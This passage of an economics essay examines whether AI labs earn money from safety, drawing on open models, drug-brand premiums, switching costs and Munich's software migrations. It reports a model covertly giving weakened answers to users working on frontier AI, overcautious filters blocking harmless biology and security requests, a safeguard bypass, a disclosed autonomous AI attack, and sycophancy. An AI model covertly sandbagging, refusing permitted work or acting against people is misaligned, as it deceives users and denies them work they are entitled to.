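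Their best evidence on copying comes from a leak. In early 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its first Llama model to people who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. By the end of that year, according to their tally, 30 percent of the large language models from start-ups and academic groups derived from Llama or its direct descendants. Customers still flocked to the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

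The forecast was right about the frontier, where the same three companies still led in late 2026, but too pessimistic about everyone else. Moonshot and Z.ai, which were not established technology giants, trained their own models and stayed within months of the leaders. Owning the complements also mattered less to model developers than the forecast implied. Anthropic, founded in 2021, became one of the leaders while renting much of its computing. Azoulay and colleagues had allowed that new companies might take the top positions if the decisive complement was not yet visible in 2024.

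They thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant that published its weights to weaken its competitors, and they were right to doubt that Meta would keep doing so if openness conflicted with its other goals. But open models did not end up depending on Meta, because Chinese developers kept publishing strong ones.

The forecast also treated safety work as an asset that could keep competitors out. A firm that had already tested its models and handled complaints would find it easier to satisfy regulators, and strict rules might strengthen the leaders. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with GDPR, Europe's privacy regulation, after which the market for web services became more concentrated. If they are right, a lab could earn back some of its safety spending because few others could meet a strict standard. Leading labs would then have a commercial reason to support regulation,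 so smaller competitors would have reason to suspect their motives.

### Owning the businesses that use AI

A lab whose model helps discover a successful drug might earn only the price of the tokens. It could earn more if it owned part of the drug, or of the company that sells it. Peterson surveyed public documents for signs that the labs were pursuing such income. In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it was taking a stake in Thrive Holdings, which buys companies such as accounting firms and rebuilds their work around AI. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer proposed licensing agreements and payment based on results for scientific uses. Anthropic bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, in 2026, reportedly for $400 million.

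A minority shareholder in a company gets dividends and perhaps a profit when it sells its shares, but unlike a supplier, it gets none of the company's revenue directly. Record companies acquired shares in Spotify in its early years. Warner Music sold its whole stake in 2018 for $504 million, a one-time payment equal to only about an eighth of Warner's revenue that year.

The partner may also keep the valuable part. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that Ginkgo Bioworks ran in its automated laboratory, and the partners reported a 40 percent cut in the cost of producing one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. The terms are not public, so OpenAI may receive a royalty or only its usual fees. The robot maker Figure had worked with OpenAI but decided to develop its own models, because it needed software that fitted its machines and OpenAI had many other priorities. If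 models become a commodity, such partners will have even less reason to share their profits with the labs that supply them.

Isomorphic Labs, a company spun out of Google DeepMind, develops its own drug candidates. It could keep most of the income from a successful drug, but it has to pay for the trials and for failed candidates.

### Who takes care of a free model

A company that gives its model away has no margin on the model to lose. It can lose the margin on what it sells alongside the model, but only from customers who give up both. In the earlier example based on Klein and Leffler, careless work saved a firm $2 per customer a year, and the interest rate was 10 percent. Suppose a cloud company gives away a model and earns $10 a year from each user's computing, which is worth $100 today if it continues indefinitely. If every disappointed user also left the cloud, careful work would be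 worth its cost if users had at least a 2 percent chance of discovering a lapse. But most of them might run a different model on the same cloud. If only one in ten left, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 20 percent for careful work to be worth its cost.

The incentive to be careful is weaker still for a company that sells chips for nearly every model. If one in a hundred disappointed users stopped needing its chips, it would lose an average of $1 per disappointed user, so carelessness would be profitable even if every lapse were discovered.

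A dominant supplier has a reason to be careful that its smaller rivals lack. If an accident frightened people away from AI in general, Nvidia would bear much of the industry's loss. So it might gain from funding safety research that benefits every developer, even though it gains little from making its own free model safer than the others. Because Nemotron is free, Nvidia would also lose little revenue by testing it for another month, since customers would keep buying chips to run other models.

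Integration most affects a firm's control over how its product is used. Spotify can remove a recording for all its listeners at once, which nobody could do with CDs. Similarly, Alibaba can monitor the use of Qwen and withdraw access to it on Alibaba Cloud, but it can do neither for copies that people run elsewhere.

Hosts of the largest open models have some of this control too, because most users of a model the size of Kimi K3 have to rent it from a company that could check who they are and what they do. Hosts might not pay for such checks, since a customer who looked suspicious could move to another host of the same model. Hosts lack even this control over smaller models, because people can run them on their own machines.

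Owning businesses that use its AI makes a lab bear more of the harm its models cause, but only within those businesses. For example, a lab that owns a drug company loses money if its model proposes a compound that fails in trials, and drug regulators would examine the compound before anyone could sell it.

Meta's move to closed models improved two of the five incentives, whatever its reasons were. Meta can now charge developers for Muse Spark, which gives it a profit margin to lose, and it can cut off users who misuse the model. It cannot cut off people who misuse copies of Llama they have already downloaded.

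## Charging more for a trusted brand

A company without scarce chips or a catalogue of songs may still own a name that people trust, and some buyers will pay more for it than for an equivalent product. Medicines offer the cleanest test of what a name is worth. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the brand, so whatever extra the brand can still charge must come from something other than the ingredient.

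### When generics arrive

Since 1984, a generic maker in the United States has been able to rely on the large trials that showed the drug to be safe and effective, instead of repeating them. It must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its version is bioequivalent, meaning that it delivers the drug into the blood at about the same rate and in about the same amount as the brand. In the usual test, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both versions at different times, and researchers measure the drug in their blood after each. For total exposure and for peak concentration, the 90 percent confidence interval for the ratio of generic to brand must lie between 80 and 125 percent. A generic that averaged 20 percent below the brand would fail, because about half of its interval would fall below the limit, though people sometimes think the rule allows this.

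Once a generic is approved, someone other than the patient can choose the manufacturer. According to Saha and Xu (2021), in *The 'Generic Competition Paradox' Revisited*, most US states require pharmacists to dispense the generic unless the doctor's prescription forbids it, and insurers charge patients least for generics. A patient prescribed the brand can therefore leave with the generic without having considered either name. Danzon and Furukawa (2011), in *Cross-National Evidence on Generic Pharmaceuticals*, contrast pharmacy-driven markets like the US with physician-driven markets, where the doctor's choice of product has more influence and a familiar name can matter more.

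Brands can lose most of their sales within a year. Pfizer's American revenue from the cholesterol drug Lipitor fell from about $5 billion in 2011 to under $1 billion in 2012, the first full year of generic competition. By 2019 generics made up about 90 percent of American prescription drug purchases, according to the Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Analysis Find More Evidence Linking Generic Competition to Lower Prices*, though that figure includes drugs whose patents ran out decades ago.

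Generic drugs get cheaper as more companies make them. In the FDA report *Generic Competition and Drug Prices*, Conrad and Lutter (2019) studied 181 drug products that first faced a generic between 2015 and 2017. They compared each month's average generic price with the brand's price in the three months before generics arrived.

| Number of generic makers | Median discount, manufacturers' prices | Median discount, pharmacies' invoice prices |
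|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 31% |
| 2 | 54% | 44% |
| 4 | 79% | 73% |
| 6 or more | Over 95% | Over 95% |

In Bertrand's model, two sellers are enough to push the price down to marginal cost. In these data, two generic makers still charged nearly half of the old brand price, and it took six or more to remove almost all of the margin. Many drugs never attract that many, and about 61 percent of the monthly observations came from products with only one or two generic makers.

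The FDA figures cover only drugs sold to retail pharmacies, and they leave out rebates to insurers and the companies that manage their drug benefits. ASPE's *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from the planning office of the US health department, found that prices fell more slowly in Medicare data for 2007 to 2022, by 20 percent with about three competitors and by 70 to 80 percent with ten or more after three years. The two studies measure prices at different points, so the gap between them does not show that competition has weakened.

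### Raising the price for loyal buyers

The brand's own price often moves differently. In a hypothetical market, a brand-name pill costs $1 to make and 100 people buy it at $10, for a profit of $900. Ten of them trust the name enough to pay $12, but the other 90 would pay no more than $10. Before generics arrive, raising the price to $12 would lose the company those 90 customers and cut its profit to $110.

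Then a generic appears at $2, and the 90 switch. If the company cut its own price to $2, it would earn at most $100, and only if it kept every customer. If it stayed at $10, it would earn $90 from the loyal ten. Raising the price to $12 would earn $110, which makes it the most profitable choice. The company keeps about an eighth of its old profit, and competition has raised the price its remaining customers pay.

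The economist F. M. Scherer named this pattern the generic competition paradox in 1993. Frank and Salkever's *Pricing, Patent Loss and the Market for Pharmaceuticals* (1991) had explained it with a model that also divides buyers into a loyal group and a price-sensitive one. Their *Generic Entry and the Pricing of Pharmaceuticals* (1997) examined 32 drugs that lost patent protection in the early to mid-1980s. Brand prices rose after generics entered, while generic prices fell sharply.

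Newer data support only part of this. Saha and Xu followed 78 branded products from January 2009 to March 2020. Relative to prescription drug prices overall, the brands' list prices rose 6.0 percent a year before generics arrived and fell 1.3 percent a year afterwards. They conclude that the paradox does not exist, and suggest that insurers and substitution laws have become much more powerful since the 1980s.

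That conclusion goes further than their results. The brands kept raising their dollar prices, only more slowly, and a relative fall of 1.3 percent a year is tiny next to a generic discount of 80 or 90 percent. Brands also raised prices faster where the manufacturer sold an authorised generic, which is the same drug without the brand name. The two-group model would predict this, since the company can sell the unbranded version to price-sensitive buyers and charge loyal ones more. But list prices leave out rebates, so insurers may have paid less for brands than these figures suggest.

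A lab in the same position would lose more with each customer who left, but it would earn less overall. In the example, the margin per customer rises from $9 to $11, which by Klein and Leffler's reasoning strengthens the incentive not to disappoint customers. But the cost of making a model safer does not fall when customers leave. A $200 safety project would have taken 22 percent of the old profit, but it costs more than all of the new profit.

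### What pharmacists buy

In 2013, the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, with the same dose and active ingredient. Loyal Bayer buyers may know something about the brand that others have missed, or they may not know that the cheaper product is the same. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) separated these explanations by looking at what experts buy for themselves.

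The economists used records of more than 77 million shopping trips from 2004 to 2011, by households that scanned the barcodes of what they bought. In surveys, the shoppers gave their occupations and tried to name the active ingredient in five brands of headache remedy. The average respondent got 59 percent right, and pharmacists got 89 percent. The economists then compared informed and uninformed shoppers who bought from the same chain, in the same area and the same quarter, and adjusted for income and other characteristics.

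National brands made up 9 percent of pharmacists' headache remedy purchases, compared with 26 percent for the average shopper. After the adjustments, pharmacists and doctors were 15 percentage points more likely than others to buy the store's version. Knowing all five ingredients had a similar effect, of 19 points. Among shoppers who knew the ingredients and thought store brands just as safe, occupation and education hardly mattered, so the experts' knowledge seems to explain their choices.

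The team estimated that if everybody shopped like a pharmacist or doctor, and prices stayed the same, the national brands would lose half their profit on headache remedies. This assumes that a brand is worth the same to an expert as to anyone else. The assumption could be wrong if believing in a brand makes a painkiller work better, which experiments on placebo effects suggest can happen. The households in the panel may also have been keener on bargains than most shoppers.

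Much of the premium on headache remedies therefore depends on people not knowing what the product is. The premium can still discourage carelessness, since Bayer would lose money if a contaminated batch frightened customers away. But a company whose customers overrate its product can protect the premium by advertising as well as by improving quality. Bronnenberg and colleagues found some suggestive evidence of this, since customers' knowledge seemed to affect purchases more for heavily advertised health products.

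### When the name carries information

Chefs still bought national brands in most food categories. They chose store brands for 77 percent of their salt, sugar and baking soda purchases, compared with 60 percent for the average shopper. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef lowered the chance of buying a national brand by only about 2 percent on average. Recipes differ between brands, and chefs still think some are worth paying for.

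A brand name can also be useful evidence of a medicine's quality. Bronnenberg and colleagues mention a generic antidepressant that the FDA found to work less well than the original, probably because of the coating that controls its release, and a 2006 recall of a store-brand painkiller that might have contained metal fragments. Tests before approval don't catch everything, and a company with a valuable brand has more to lose from a bad batch.

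AI models are closer to this second kind of product, because no regulator certifies that a free model is as safe as a paid one. Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in safety, so a bank that cannot run its own tests might reasonably pay more for a model from a developer with a good record. A reliable safety test would remove part of that premium, because any free model that passed would be like a generic. A developer whose model failed would lose customers to labs whose models passed.

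Software could also choose for the customer, as the pharmacist does. Routing tools already send each request to whichever model is cheap and good enough for the job. If the person who benefits from an answer never sees which lab supplied it, the lab's name has value only to whoever sets the router's rules.

### What the Pentagon dispute did for Anthropic

Anthropic has built its name on safety more than any other leading lab, so its customers' behavior is the best available evidence on whether a reputation for safety earns money. In February 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It lost its Pentagon contract on 27 February, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the next day.

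Consumers reacted at once. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), an analysis for the app-data company Sensor Tower, reports that US uninstalls of OpenAI's ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from Friday to Saturday. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 37 percent on Friday and another 51 percent on Saturday, when it became the most downloaded app in the United States. Claude's in-app subscription revenue grew about 60 percent over the two days.

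ChatGPT lost few users, though. Its daily American users fell 13 percent on the Saturday but were only 2 percent below the previous week's number, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. Claude had also been growing before the dispute. It rose from 124th place in Apple's American store on 28 January to 42nd on 8 February, and Anthropic told EMARKETER that paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year (*Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS*). Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on the business unclear.

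Anthropic earns much more of its revenue from businesses than from consumers, and the businesses did not leave. In April it passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp that Axios cited. Its coding tools were very popular by then, so the lead is only weak evidence that companies were rewarding its stand on surveillance and weapons, but it does suggest that the dispute had not scared most of them off.

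The federal government, also a customer, reacted much more harshly. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have since disagreed on whether the designation was lawful. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. The company said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

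The same refusal therefore improved Anthropic's reputation with some buyers and damaged it with others. Drug brands rarely have this problem, because no buyer wants metal in a painkiller. People disagree about which uses of AI are harmful, so a lab known for refusing certain uses may lose a large customer who wants them.

### Complaints about refusals

Customers were less enthusiastic about safety when it interrupted their work. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters that sent risky requests on some subjects to a weaker model. Anthropic had tuned the filters cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests, though it said they acted in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. At first the company blocked almost all biology requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed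 the release by weeks or months. The crude filter let Anthropic start selling the model sooner, but it annoyed people with ordinary medical questions.

Fortune (2026) reported that Fable could give deliberately weakened answers, without saying so, to users who asked for help developing frontier AI models. The restriction affected only about 0.03 percent of traffic, but it caused anger, and users could not be sure that their own answers had not been weakened. Critics objected that a tool should either do what they asked or tell them it would not. Willison (2026) noted on 11 June that Anthropic had promised to make the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

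On 12 June the government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with an extra filter, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stopped more harmless coding requests than before, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Security professionals complained to SecurityBrief that terms central to their routine work often triggered the filters.

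Anthropic eased the safeguards in two steps. In August it retrained the biology filter, which cut requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. On 1 September it released Fable 5.1, whose cyber filters intervened about 60 percent less often per session in its coding tool. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the changes to price, data retention and safeguards as a response to customer feedback. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users had wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

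These changes combined better filters with looser rules. Research that teaches a filter to tell a question about blood tests from one about growing a virus helps customers without making misuse easier. But Anthropic also let ordinary users search for software vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, a use it had previously blocked. It still redirected requests to write attacks that exploit those vulnerabilities and restricted professional biology research to vetted users.

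Free models may have made the looser rule easier to justify. Anthropic checked the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report and found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could also identify them, so blocking such searches probably protected few people.

Customers also disliked a rule that let Anthropic store their data to look for misuse. Mowshowitz lists the rule, along with disappointing models, among several reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter. Anthropic responded with a new system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and still searches it automatically for misuse. By default, the customer rather than Anthropic does any human review. This may work well against a rogue employee or a stolen account, but less well if the organisation itself is misusing the model.

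A lab loses less by being strict when its rivals are strict too. In the same week, OpenAI announced that it would at first restrict its Astra model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers, and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*. A customer who left Anthropic because of its filters would have found filters at OpenAI too. An open-weight model would have been less restrictive, but several months behind.

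### Harm that customers do not see

A company's brand suffers from failures that buyers notice and can trace to the company. False refusals meet both conditions, since the customer sees each one and knows which lab's filter caused it. When a filter misses a harmful request, the victim is usually someone other than the customer and may never learn which model the attacker used.

British financial regulators announced each enforcement case only once, together with the penalty, so economists could measure the whole share-price reaction at a single moment. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found that the average fall in market value was almost nine times the financial penalty. All of the reputational loss came from cases in which the company had harmed its customers or investors. When it had harmed third parties, its share price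 if anything rose slightly. This agrees with the earlier studies of polluters, and in a summary for VoxEU the three economists conclude that fines for harming third parties should be much larger.

A rare disaster can cost outsiders far more than it costs the lab in lost customers. Suppose a lab has a million customers, each worth $1,000 to it in future margin, or $1 billion in total. A strict filter drives away one customer in a hundred each year, costing the lab $10 million. Without the filter, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody uses the model for an attack that costs outsiders $50 billion. That is an expected harm of $50 million a year, so the filter is clearly worth having. But if investigators trace the attack to the lab half the time, and a fifth of its customers then leave, the filter saves the lab only $100,000 a year on average. Even if every customer left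 after every attack, the filter would save it only $1 million a year, because the lab can lose at most the $1 billion its customers are worth.

Even loss-of-control harm may not drive away many customers, though an AI system that attacks a company on its own is frightening and makes headlines. OpenAI paused some of its work on models after the attack it disclosed in July 2026. Yet Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter, mainly because of the quality of the two companies' models. Some customers may have left OpenAI over the incident, but too few left to offset those who liked its products.

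Anthropic's prospectus describes such risks from a shareholder's position. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk warnings in a filing of roughly 300, including the possibility of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that it has little about the risks to everybody else. Securities law requires a company to tell investors what could reduce the value of their shares, so harm to outsiders belongs in a prospectus only so far as it would also hurt the company, through lawsuits, regulation or lost sales. Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, in which case much of the cost would fall on people who had never bought its product.

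## Locking customers in

A company may keep paying for a product it no longer prefers because switching to a cheaper one is expensive. Its staff know the old program, its files are in that program's format, and its other software connects to it. Switching costs like these can let a seller keep its price up even when a free product does the same job.

### What a switching cost is worth

Suppose a company pays its supplier a yearly price p, and a rival sells an equivalent product for c. Moving would cost the company S once, for converting files, retraining staff and so on. Money spent on moving could have earned interest at a yearly rate r, so moving costs the company rS a year for as long as it uses the product. In return it saves p − c a year. It therefore stays as long as

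p − c ≤ rS

If switching suppliers costs a customer $1 million and the interest rate is 10 percent, the current supplier can charge up to $100,000 a year more than a rival, even if the rival charges nothing. *Switching Costs* (Shapiro and Varian, 1998) gives a slightly smaller premium, about $91,000, because its customer pays at the start of each period. Its formula is r/(1+r) times S, where r is the interest rate and S is the switching cost.

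The formula assumes that the company will need the product indefinitely. If it expects to replace the product in three years anyway, it has only three years to recover the $1 million, so it would accept a premium of about $400,000 a year. In both cases the extra payments are worth $1 million today, so lock-in can never make a customer worth more than S to the supplier.

### Why new customers get bargains

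Suppliers compete to sign up a customer because they know what it will be worth once it is locked in. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) explains this with a two-period model. Suppose serving a company costs any supplier $2 million a year, and ignore interest. In the second year the existing supplier can charge almost $3 million, because a rival would need at least $2 million and the company would spend another $1 million on moving. Suppliers foresee that $1 million profit and bid the first year's price down to $1 million. The company pays $4 million over the two years, which is what serving it costs, and the supplier earns nothing overall.

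Farrell and Klemperer think competition rarely works this well. Very low opening prices attract customers who leave when the offer ends, and firms may spend the money on marketing instead of discounts. Firms with many settled customers may also stop trying to win each other's. On balance, they expect switching costs to raise prices. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, adds that the few laboratory experiments support this, but there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

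Cabral (2012) finds in *Switching Costs and Equilibrium Prices* that the effect of switching costs on prices depends on how competitive the market already was. In a very competitive market, competition for new customers lowers prices more than power over existing customers raises them, so switching costs push prices down further. If the leading labs are as evenly matched as Narayanan and Kapur believe, they may have to give up much of what lock-in would earn them by charging less to win customers.

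A supplier that charges everybody the same price must choose between a high price, which earns more from its existing customers, and a low price, which attracts new ones. Firms with many customers choose the high price and leave customers new to the market to smaller rivals, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. A lab that kept its token prices high to profit from existing customers would likewise leave new ones to companies that host open-weight models.

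### Munich leaves Microsoft and comes back

Microsoft Office has had free rivals for more than twenty years. Varian (2001), in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, wrote that Sun Microsystems gave away its StarOffice suite because it could not otherwise make headway against Microsoft's lead. The free OpenOffice was built from StarOffice's code, and LibreOffice from OpenOffice's. All three can open Microsoft's files, though not perfectly.

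Munich decided to leave Microsoft in 2003. Microsoft was ending support for Windows NT 4, which the city used throughout, so Munich had to change systems either way. The European Commission's *Declaration of Independence* (2011) reports that consultants put the five-year cost at €35 million for newer Microsoft software and €37 million for Linux and free office programs, including staff and training. The council accepted the higher cost to avoid depending on one supplier. The totals were close partly because Microsoft's upgrade would also have required new systems and training. A supplier that forces an upgrade makes leaving relatively cheap, since its customers have to spend much of the money anyway.

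Licences were a small part of the cost of switching, and Munich expected to save only €3 million on them over five years. Its project cost €35 million, including the time staff spent in training. Training was the largest item, at 38 percent, and the other large ones were moving to OpenOffice and adapting specialist software. In 2006 the city had 13,700 document templates, almost one for every employee, and two developers worked full time on WollMux, an add-on that filled in its letterheads and forms.

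By 2013 the city had finished moving about 14,800 of its 29,000 users to its own version of Linux. Estimates disagree on whether this saved money. Linux Today's *No Microsoft, open source software really is cheaper, insists Munich* gives the city's estimate of €23 million for the switch, compared with €34 million for staying with Microsoft. It also cites a study HP produced for Microsoft, which estimated €60.6 million for the switch and €17 million for staying.

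Political control of the city changed in 2014, and in November 2017 the council voted to return to Windows. Silicon UK's *Munich Approves €49.3m Windows 10 Migration Plan* reported that migrating 29,000 computers would cost €49.3 million and finish in late 2022 or early 2023. A councillor from the ruling coalition told The Register's *Munich council* (2017) that about half of the roughly 800 programs the city needed did not run on Linux. Critics blamed politics and poor organisation. A report the city had commissioned from Accenture, a Microsoft partner, also found that the most important problems were organisational.

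In 2018 the council separately decided to replace LibreOffice with Microsoft Office, and it now faced switching costs in the opposite direction. The City of Munich's *Umstieg von LibreOffice auf Microsoft Office* (2018), the paper that proposed the move, reports that a search of staff folders found more than 100,000 templates and forms. Staff still used about 8,000 of them, and 4,500 were complex enough to need converting, along with more than 300 macros (small programs inside documents). The paper estimated a one-off cost of €19.97 million compared with carrying on as before, or about €670 for each of 30,000 installations. LibreOffice had locked the city in too, but nobody owned the free program, so nobody could charge a premium for it.

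The city was willing to pay this mainly because other organisations used Office. Saving an Office spreadsheet in LibreOffice, or the reverse, regularly damaged the file. The city's electronic records system had add-ins for Word and Outlook but none for LibreOffice. When one department wanted a new environmental database, no supplier offered a standard connection to LibreOffice. Munich could convert its own templates, but it could not change the software that its suppliers and other authorities used.

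The financial case for going back to Microsoft Office was weak. KPMG's *Analyse und wirtschaftliche Bewertung der Umstiegsszenarien von LibreOffice auf Microsoft Office* (2018) found that running costs would hardly differ between the two. KPMG scored the benefits of Office without valuing them in euros, because the city had brought the deadline forward by five weeks and only about half of the departments supplied the data KPMG asked for.

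Other public bodies have also found that free software costs a good deal to run. The City of Bern calculated that licences made up only about 14 percent of the cost of running its IT infrastructure, and that support contracts would use up part of the saving. Organisations would still need the money they had been spending on licences after switching, according to a talk on Munich's experience published by the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2024), Germany's computing society.

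The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is nevertheless moving its whole administration, with 60,000 computers, to open-source software (Niemeyer 2026, *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig*). According to heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft*, the state's digital ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence fees in 2026 and to spend a one-time €9 million that year. On those figures the switch would pay for itself in about seven months, not counting what the state had already spent on earlier stages. ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (October 2026) reported that 49 percent of the state's employees rated the change positively.

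Schleswig-Holstein's licence saving is about €250 per computer a year. Munich's original project cost about €2,500 per workplace, so the largest premium the formula allows, 10 percent of that, is also about €250. The match is partly luck, since the figures are many years apart and count different things, but it is consistent with Microsoft charging roughly as much as switching costs allowed. The state's government also wanted independence from its suppliers, which the formula leaves out.

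### How a lab could hold its customers

A model has no equivalent of Office's file formats, because instructions written in plain English more or less work on any model. Narayanan and Kapur describe five other ways a lab could lock in its customers.

A lab can lock customers in by accumulating their conversation histories, uploaded documents, custom instructions and working procedures, until a rival's model would have to learn the business from scratch. Most company data is still in older systems, such as those of Salesforce and SAP, so labs are trying to supply the agents that work across them. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Tag, which Narayanan and Kapur consider perhaps the first major release designed to work like an employee instead of a tool. An agent on every team would learn things that nobody had written down. They argue that the company would be unable to drop the agent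 unless it could take that knowledge elsewhere.

Another approach is to build an ecosystem. Windows became harder to leave as other firms wrote programs for it. Labs have had little success with this so far. OpenAI's marketplace for customised versions of ChatGPT did not take off, and Claude has too few plugins to keep customers from leaving. A lab could also improve its model by training on its customers' data, which would attract more customers. Companies have been reluctant to allow this, though Narayanan and Kapur note that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start the process.

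Contracts can hold customers more directly, through multi-year terms, spending commitments and prepaid credits. But large buyers often insist on a way out before they sign, and competition authorities can easily spot restrictive terms. Microsoft and Google can use a stronger version of this strategy by adding AI to office software that companies already pay for.

People also get used to a product. They learn its quirks and may forget how to do the work without it. Some become attached to one model's personality. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the slogan #Keep4o, many of them because they missed the model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, when it said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The attachment was therefore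 intense but not widespread. Attachment to a particular model also helps a lab keep customers only as long as the lab keeps that model running. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, its admirers could have moved it to another host.

The last strategy, charging for results, mostly lets a lab collect more from customers who are already locked in. If an AI system saves a company $500,000 a year, a lab might ask for a fifth of the saving, or $100,000 a year above the cost of the service. A company that would have to spend $1 million to move would barely accept that. If the lab asked for two fifths, or $200,000 a year, the company would do better to move, no matter how much the system was saving it.

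### What makes leaving cheaper

Customers and competitors are working to lower S with routing tools and shared standards. In 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to software and data. OpenAI and Google both adopted it, so a company that switches to another lab's model can often keep the connections it has built. Narayanan and Kapur think that if such standards keep the connecting layer simple and replaceable, the profit may go to the firms that install AI and to their clients. They want governments to set portability requirements before customers are locked in. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a rival. From January 2027, providers may not charge for this.

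AI can also do much of the conversion work. At two days each, Munich's 4,500 complex templates would take one programmer about 36 years to convert. Coding agents could do most of it in days, and the result is easy to check because a converted form should look and behave like the original. This makes it cheaper for customers to leave a lab, but also to leave Microsoft or SAP for a lab's product.

Such tools lower some switching costs more than others. The invented figures below are for a company that wants to move its customer-service system to another lab's model.

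| What the company has to do | Cost without the tools | Cost with the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild connections and instructions | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| Move stored documents and memory | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Test the new model on its own work | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Retrain staff | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Write off prepaid credits | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Total (S)** | **$1,000,000** | **$500,000** |
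| **Highest yearly premium at 10 percent** | **$100,000** | **$50,000** |

Testing may become the main technical obstacle to switching models. A company that has spent months learning where one model goes wrong would have to repeat that work for another, and it needs to test more when mistakes could do more harm. A trustworthy public safety test would lower S by replacing part of this work for every customer.

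### When a customer cannot easily leave

By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, a firm has less reason to take care when it expects a free copy to wipe out its margin. Lock-in gives a lab more reason to take care, because the lab has more future profit to lose if its customers would stay after a free copy appeared.

Locked-in customers also tolerate lower quality. If switching to a rival costs $1 million, the company in the formula will stay even if that leaves it $100,000 a year worse off. The lab can raise its price by the full $100,000, or raise it by $40,000 and let unreliable answers cost the company the other $60,000. Farrell and Klemperer point out that firms can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices, and that fixing the price in a contract doesn't solve the problem if the contract can't also specify quality. A long contract with a fixed token price might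 therefore push a lab to save money by taking less care.

Lock-in therefore protects a lab from small failures more than from large ones. If a chatbot annoys some customers every week, the company using it will not spend $1 million on moving to another lab, but it would if a data leak made it expect losses of $5 million. The first lab would then lose the future premium it was counting on, up to $1 million. Harm to outsiders would rarely cause the company to leave, because its own losses would be small.

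Customers may also get worse at noticing failures. Narayanan and Kapur observe that the quality of writing or advice is hard to judge even afterwards, so buyers rely on reputation. If staff have stopped doing a task themselves, they have less to compare the model's work against.

Lock-in lets a lab take more time over testing once customers have settled, but pushes it to release sooner before they have. Suppose a rival releases a model that would be worth $300,000 a year more to a company, and the company's current lab expects to match it after three more months of testing. The company would gain $75,000 by switching and spend $1 million to do it, so the lab can finish testing with little risk of losing the customer. Before customers have settled, each one is worth up to S to whichever lab signs it first, so a lab that tests for three more months may lose customers for years. In 2026 OpenAI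 and Anthropic were still setting up services businesses to get their models into more companies, so the pressure to hurry was probably stronger.

A faulty model is also harder to stop once it is deeply embedded. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users too much, yet users later resisted losing the model. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for almost three weeks in June 2026, customers could fall back on other models. A company whose payroll and customer records depended on one lab's agents might have no such option. Munich gave itself about five years to replace its Linux computers after the vote.

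This matters most for loss-of-control harm, because the safest response to an agent that behaves strangely is to switch it off at once. If that would stop a company's work, its managers will be tempted to wait for more evidence, and so will the lab, which may have to compensate the company. A company with a second model tested and ready can act sooner, but it can also leave the lab more easily, so a lab that wants to keep its customers has a commercial reason not to help them prepare one. The law can require such preparation instead. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and insurers since January 2025, requires them to plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports a critical function.

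## Paying for news through advertising, subscriptions and bundles

Readers could easily switch newspapers, and rivals could legally repeat any fact a paper had uncovered. American papers still earned high profits until about 2000 because most of their revenue came from advertisers who had few other ways to reach a town's residents. The web gave advertisers better options, which hurt papers more than the copying of articles did.

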